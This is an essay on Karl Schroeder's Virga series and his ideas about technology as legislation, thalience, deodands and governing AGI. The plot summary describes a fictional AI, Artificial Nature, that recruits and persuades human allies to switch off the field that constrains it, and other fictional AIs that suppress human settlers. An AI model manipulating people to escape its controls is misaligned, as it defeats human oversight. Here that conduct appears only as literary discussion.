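About five years after the night without the field, Artificial Nature changes its approach. According to the synopsis on Schroeder's website, if it can't batter the gates down, "it will talk them open". This strategy makes sense because Candesce's field stops machines but doesn't prevent Artificial Nature from winning over humans with promises. A human ally can go where Artificial Nature cannot, and can also raise an army.

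Inshiri Ferance, whom Horton calls scheming, is such an ally. Her bargain for control of Virga is obviously flawed, because once the field was gone, her power would depend on a partner that no longer needed her and that she could not force to keep its word. Metaphorosis found her unconvincing, with only a thin motive for her cruelty. Her cousin Jacoby Sarto, a former despot, is harder to read. In the prologue, he sees through the official story about the hibernating animal, recognises Antaea behind her false name and slips her his card. The synopsis suggests he might save Virga and then seize it for himself.

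Other people are on the wrong side for better reasons. According to the Metaphorosis review, the heroes of the earlier books are on both sides, each fighting for what they think is best. Peter, another Goodreads reader, noticed that some of the antagonists believe they are doing the right thing, and that a reader could share their philosophy and object only to their decisions. The field does harm people, including by shortening their lives, so an offer to remove it can be honest and still be dangerous.

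Leal brings an offer of alliance from the emissary's civilisation, and her opponents say that this offer is the trick. Both sides tell the nations of Virga that powerful strangers want to help them and that the other side has been fooled. Nobody in Virga can easily check these claims, and the field doesn't help, because it would disable a friendly machine as surely as a hostile one. People have to judge the offers by what the strangers have done. Leal has good evidence of this kind, since the emissary has repeatedly saved her life, but most of it happened outside Virga, where her audience could not see it.

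Her side therefore has to persuade people too. In the passage that Switzer quotes, the speaker who fears a lukewarm response from the nations says that "our first tool will be outrage and excitement". This is a practical answer to indifference, but it is worrying because Ferance could use the same tool, and excitement does not obviously make people better at deciding whom to trust.

The argument leads to a battle. Tom describes most of the book's second half as a single engagement in which one fleet tries to reach Candesce and another tries to stop it, with betrayals and reversals along the way. Plotkin mentions a chase into the heart of the live reactor. Despite the diplomacy, the outcome depends on who reaches Candesce first, as it did in the first book.

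At the crucial moment, someone from outside Virga works out how the field operates. Tom called this "the ultimate Deus Ex Machina", because Artificial Nature had presumably been trying to do so for centuries without success. One possible defence is that some outsiders, such as Keir's group, the Renaissance, resist Artificial Nature, and people who still want to understand things might discover what its search through designs had missed. This would explain why a solution was possible, though not why it arrived just in time. The discovery would also change what is at stake, since anyone who understands the field has a better chance of defeating it, repairing it or building another.

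Virga's defenders defeat Artificial Nature's attempt to shut down the field. The Metaphorosis reviewer points out that they win partly through cruelty and exploitation, and suspects that Schroeder did not notice. Readers disagree about how much the victory settles. On Goodreads, Anatoly thought that the characters mostly fought each other and that the result was almost inconsequential, while Micah found the world's final structure self-consistent and the resolution satisfying. Sauvé was content with the ending and enjoyed the book's argument that even omnipotent beings should keep some part of the universe where limits still apply.

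## What suppression costs, and Schroeder's views on choosing technology

The field that protects Virga also harms its people, even when no one is trying to invade. Horton names two of these harms, shortened lives and stunted knowledge, and thinks they give the series some ambiguity. Both would follow from the lack of electronics. A doctor in Virga has no electronic monitors or scanners, let alone the nanotechnology available outside, and a scholar has no computer or electronic instruments.

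### The Crier in the Dark

Physics explains part of the ignorance in Virga, but some of it is deliberate, as the prologue of *Ashes of Candesce* shows. Leal's sunless country, Abyss, wants to reassure other nations about its vanishing towns and the voice known as the Crier in the Dark. The government takes diplomats and reporters on a cruise, serves them champagne and shows them the supposed culprit, a city-sized animal called a "capital bug". A capital bug's horns are normally so loud that no ordinary creature can survive within a mile, but this one is silent and covered in frost. Officials say it attacked, caused a panic and then hibernated in the cold.

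Schroeder gives the reader several reasons to doubt this. Capital bugs do not normally live so far from the suns. Jacoby Sarto tells Antaea that one disappeared about a month earlier from the fringes of Meridian, where witnesses saw ships circling it and heard artillery. The sleeping bug's horns seem to have dark pits, as though someone had shot them to keep it quiet. Antaea knows this proves little, since the navy would also have fired at the horns of a bug that really was attacking. But then a government minister mistakes her for a serving Home Guard officer and asks, "Do you think this explanation works?"

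The government's motives are ordinary, since foreigners have been asking about Abyss's safety, loyalties and trade agreements. Antaea thinks its bureaucrats, whose records have no place for monsters, would readily invent an answer, and she admits to herself that she wanted to believe the one they gave. The Guard's motives are less clear. Leal wrote in an earlier letter that the government would not let the Guard in to investigate, yet the two are now cooperating. When Antaea asks a Guard lieutenant why his organisation is lying, he tells her to leave on the next ship.

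Secrecy could protect the field, since people who know nothing about it cannot plot to switch it off. But this lie puts people in danger. The vanished towns were remote, and their inhabitants came to market only once or twice a year. Similar communities could have protected themselves if they had known what was happening. The lie also leaves Virga's nations badly prepared to judge an offer from outside. Their low technology makes such deceptions easier to maintain. No ship could have found the capital bug in the dark without the rope and beacon that led to it, so the government could control who saw the evidence.

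*The Sunless Countries* shows a harsher form of control in the same nation, after the Eternists take power. The SFRevu reviewer, whom Schroeder quotes on his web page for the novel, describes Leal's position as one familiar to intellectuals under emerging fascism. She can cooperate with the Eternists to protect the knowledge they want to suppress and hope they lose power in her lifetime, or she can oppose them openly and put herself at risk. The reviewer also liked the folly of a regime that faces threats from a realm it has declared non-existent.

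The field does not cause this persecution, and governments with plenty of computers have persecuted scholars too. But centuries of isolation make the Eternists' beliefs about Virga much harder to refute. Those beliefs also let them avoid the awkward political question of whether to keep suppressing technology, because if Virga has always existed, nobody chose to have the field.

### Who chose the field?

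Whoever installed the field in Candesce made the decision for every later generation. Most people living at the time of the novels don't know the field exists, so they cannot consent to it. They also have little chance to leave. There is a door to Aethyr, but someone who believes nothing lies beyond Virga has no reason to look for it. Those who do learn the truth may share the fate of Antaea's sister.

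One could reply that nobody chooses the world they are born into, and that people outside Virga did not choose Artificial Nature either. A stronger argument for keeping the field is that later generations can still remove it, but may have no choice at all once it is gone. This is a good reason to be cautious, but every future generation could make the same argument, so it could justify keeping the field forever while each generation gives up years of life. At the very least, people should know what they are giving up and why, which the Guard's secrecy prevents.

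### Technology is legislation

Schroeder had been thinking about this kind of choice before he wrote the Virga novels. He told Velcro City Tourist Board in 2006 that *Lady of Mazes* had led him to conclude that "technology is legislation". In a 2014 interview with the science fiction magazine *Lightspeed*, he said that introducing a technology is functionally equivalent to passing a law that changes society. People who cannot control the technologies around them therefore lack control over part of what determines their rights.

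Suppose most families in a town buy cars. The bus company loses passengers and cuts its routes, and shops move to the edge of town, where there is room to park. Eventually, an adult without a car struggles to get to work or buy food. People live much as they would if the council had required every household to own a car. But the council would have debated such a law first, and there would be a procedure for repealing it.

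The council could have prevented some of this by paying for the buses, so the car alone did not determine how people would live. Schroeder's claim is more convincing in a weaker form, in which a technology makes one way of life the default and people have to work to keep any other. His own career illustrates the difference. In 2006 he predicted that changes such as e-books and online publishing would make it impossible for him to earn a living from fiction within twenty years, and said writers could do nothing about it because technology is legislation. Twenty years later, he offers new serialised fiction to paying subscribers over the internet, according to the *Unapocalyptic* page in the newsletter directory Reletter.

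People can also design a technology to do what a law would otherwise do. In the *Lightspeed* interview, Schroeder imagined a digital currency that could detect when too much of it had accumulated in one wallet and would then move a small fraction to empty wallets at random. This would redistribute wealth without a legislature or tax office.

If adding a technology is like passing a law, so is taking one away. The field imposes a way of life on Virga, just as computers would. Qiingi, a character in *Lady of Mazes*, says that all technologies reflect their designers' values. Ursula Pflug, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, adds that a society with little or no technology has also made a choice, or at least its powerful members have.

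### Tech locks

In *Lady of Mazes*, people have a legal right to choose which technologies operate around them. The novel takes place on Teven Coronal, a ring-shaped world near Jupiter. Its communities, called manifolds, share the same physical space but experience different realities. Tech locks keep them separate by allowing each manifold only the technologies that belong there. In Raven, people live among talking animals and trees and do without robots. Westerhaven, the home of the heroine, Livia Kodaly, allows a different set of technologies.

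Virga's nations have very different governments and customs, but the same field covers them all, so one nation cannot choose radar while its neighbour does without it. A person who dislikes the technology of one manifold can move to another, but anyone in Virga who wants a computer has to leave the world.

But the inhabitants of Teven have less freedom than this suggests. Pflug objects that they can only choose among worlds the founders designed, which gives them much less power than designing one would. She wonders why so few of them question the founders, who also hid much of Teven's history from them. The inhabitants also depend heavily on machines. When Livia was a child, the system crashed in one area, and most of the survivors eventually died or lost hope because they could not understand that a storm was real or that they had run out of food and water.

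Pflug also complains about Raven's animals. On her old farm she used to meet a coyote that would stop, look at her and her baby son for a while, and then amble on. In Raven it would have wished her good morning in English. She doubts that an imitation of nature can be as satisfying as the real thing, however many imitations people can choose from.

Local choice works best when a technology's effects stay local. If one community allows a machine that copies itself, its neighbours have to live with the copies. The plot of *Lady of Mazes* involves a similar problem. Robots and other forbidden objects begin to appear in Raven, and a mysterious invader, perhaps an AI called 3340, breaks down the barriers between manifolds to create a single culture. The tech locks do not stop it, and Livia has to leave Teven to find out what it is. Virga's field is a better defence against such an enemy because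 it has no gaps between communities, but everybody must accept the same limit, including those who would have chosen differently. Even so, according to Pflug, most people elsewhere in *Lady of Mazes* want tech locks once they have heard of them.

### Thalience and deodands

Tech locks let people choose which machines to live with. Schroeder has also asked what machines might become if people did not determine everything they think. He introduced this idea, which he calls thalience, in *Ventus*. Gautham Shenoy, who interviewed him for FactorDaily, describes it as an attempt to give nature a voice that is not a human voice in disguise. An AI may seem wise when it is only repeating what its makers expect to hear, whereas a thalient AI would understand the world through concepts it had developed itself.

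Schroeder gives the example of an aircraft that flies itself. Its computer uses a theory of aerodynamics that works even when no human is present. If machines developed and tested their own theories, these might not use the concepts of particles or energy, yet predict events as well as human physics does. People could then choose between the theories for aesthetic or spiritual reasons. Shenoy asked whether this would just reintroduce human bias at a later stage. Schroeder accepted that the process returns to humanity in the end, but said the insights would no longer be merely human.

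Such independence can be dangerous. The Winds, the AIs that govern the planet in *Ventus*, have developed concepts so different from human ones that they can no longer communicate with the settlers. The Winds regard the settlers as invaders and suppress their technology. This reverses the situation in Virga, where a machine that people built suppresses AI.

When Shenoy raised Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI, Schroeder called the idea of a rampaging AI immature. Intelligence is always about something, he said, and only that something can be an ally or a threat. An AI whose body was a forest would have a forest's ambitions, just as his mighty Brick wants only to go on being a brick. But this is not very reassuring, because a forest AI with enough power might oppose farming. In Schroeder's own novel *Ventus*, the Winds represent the planet's plants, animals and soil, and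 they knocked the human settlers back to the Stone Age.

*Stealing Worlds* (2019) brings these ideas to Earth in the near future. Its characters enter virtual worlds that are overlaid on the ordinary one and have their own economies. A summary by The Science in The Fiction compares choosing a layer of technology to choosing a reality. The novel's deodands are AIs that act for a natural system such as a river or forest. The word comes from English law, under which the Crown could once confiscate an object that had caused a death. Markwell, who interviewed Schroeder about the novel, describes deodands as a combination of AI and legal rights for nature.

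Schroeder had explained to *Lightspeed* how something similar might work. The wetlands around Toronto clean the water that flows through the city into Lake Ontario, and replacing them with treatment plants would cost billions of dollars. The wetlands could have their own software corporation and sell this service. A pod of whales could have a digital wallet. He noted that several South American countries already recognised natural systems as having rights.

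The difficulty is that whoever builds the AI can shape what it favours. A developer who wanted to dam a river could give it a deodand designed to favour dams. An AI that merely follows its maker's instructions does not represent the river independently. But if the AI is independent, its maker cannot be sure that it will protect the river in any way that people would recognise.

Schroeder has also had reason to reconsider the software that might run such a scheme. In 2014 he was enthusiastic about contracts on a blockchain, a shared digital record that no central authority controls, and said that such a contract would never cheat. He later told Markwell he was dismayed to have written a book about the good that non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership) might do, just before profiteers discredited them. The two also discussed whether code can ever make up for a lack of trust in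 society.

### Redirecting AI

Schroeder's views on real AI concern power and ownership more than suppression. In *Lockstep* (2014) he imagined a society in which individuals may own robots and live off their work, while corporations may own only single-purpose machines. When *Lightspeed* asked whether a similar rule might help today, when machines are replacing workers, he answered "maybe", but he called a guaranteed minimum income a "no-brainer". *Canadian SF Author Karl Schroeder* (Danaylov, 2020) includes discussion of why Schroeder considered AI a bit of a red herring and how people might steer the future instead of controlling it.

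Schroeder makes his fullest argument in *Dragged into the AI hype cycle*, a newsletter essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a mind at least as flexible as a human one. He thinks people are afraid that AGI will copy human power without anything to restrain it. Governing AGI is therefore part of the general problem of restraining power.

The essay contrasts two ideas of such a mind. In the first, the mind pursues a fixed goal regardless of the consequences. Schroeder doubts that this counts as real intelligence, which would involve understanding the wider context of a goal and adjusting to it. He prefers enactivism, a school of cognitive science which holds that a mind and its environment shape each other. Even a bacterium swimming towards glucose separates what matters to it from what does not. To survive, it may have to change itself as well as its surroundings, so its goals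 are not fixed.

On this view, what an AGI becomes depends on its environment. Schroeder argues that if it develops inside billionaires' businesses, it will evolve into "the ultimate wealth extraction machine" even without a hostile goal. Governments could not easily regulate it as a separate object, because some of its thinking would take place in corporate structures and in the minds of the people it influenced. He therefore wants to restrain the very rich and create open-source AGI that nobody owns. This AGI would have its own ambitions, and its environment would be all of humanity and the rest of life on Earth. People would then have no more reason to fear it than to fear another person they were going to share their lives with.

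This comparison is too comforting. People can live together partly because none of them is vastly more powerful than everyone else, and Schroeder himself says that power is what makes AGI frightening. Publishing its code would prevent one company from monopolising it, but would also give it to anyone who wanted to misuse it, and nobody could take it back. His own theory also suggests that copies of an open-source AGI could become tools for extracting wealth, because they would run in the existing economy unless that changed as well.

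Schroeder has made similar arguments more recently. In May 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that progressives must understand that technology is legislation if they want to counter the "MAGA-ization of everything". That October he complained that AI companies had adopted the business model of social media, which depends on keeping users engaged, and proposed a new kind of personal digital assistant as an alternative. In November he promoted using AI to design and carry out public policy.

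Around March 2026, according to Reletter, he wrote that people should not worry about AGI or superintelligence and should instead design a political system that "gives standing to the incomprehensible". He had already used thalience to explore how to deal with minds that humans may not understand, and this proposal would extend that problem to politics. In April, *My Library* (Schroeder, 2026) questioned the assumption that smarter means better and recommended Stephen Jay Gould's *Full House*, which argues that evolution has no general tendency towards complexity. This fits his older objections to the singularity.

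In May, Schroeder (2026) warned in *Where Do You Make the Cut?* of a "dystopia" in which systems that people do not control decide what is real and who counts as a person or a thing. He argued that existing laws cannot easily prevent this, because they assume that humans make the important decisions about other humans. He described the European Union's AI Act as a protocol for dealing with surprises, since it sets out a process for evaluating risks without saying what those risks are. This is a little unfair to the Act, which also prohibits some practices outright. He fairly consistently proposes redirecting AI rather than suppressing it, by changing who owns it, what it is for and who has a say in it.

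Some American politicians want to go further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. For a ban like this to work, legislators must define what is banned, and officials must detect breaches and punish them. The definition may be too narrow to cover a dangerous system, or so broad that it covers ordinary ones, as this bill's does according to Reason's headline. Developers may also hide their work or move it abroad. Candesce needs no inspectors or courts, because its field stops forbidden machines from running anywhere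 in Virga, whoever owns them. But the field's designers also had to decide what to block, and it blocks a hospital scanner as well as a hostile AI. Congress could amend a law to allow the scanner, whereas for most of the series nobody in Virga understands the field well enough to make an exception.
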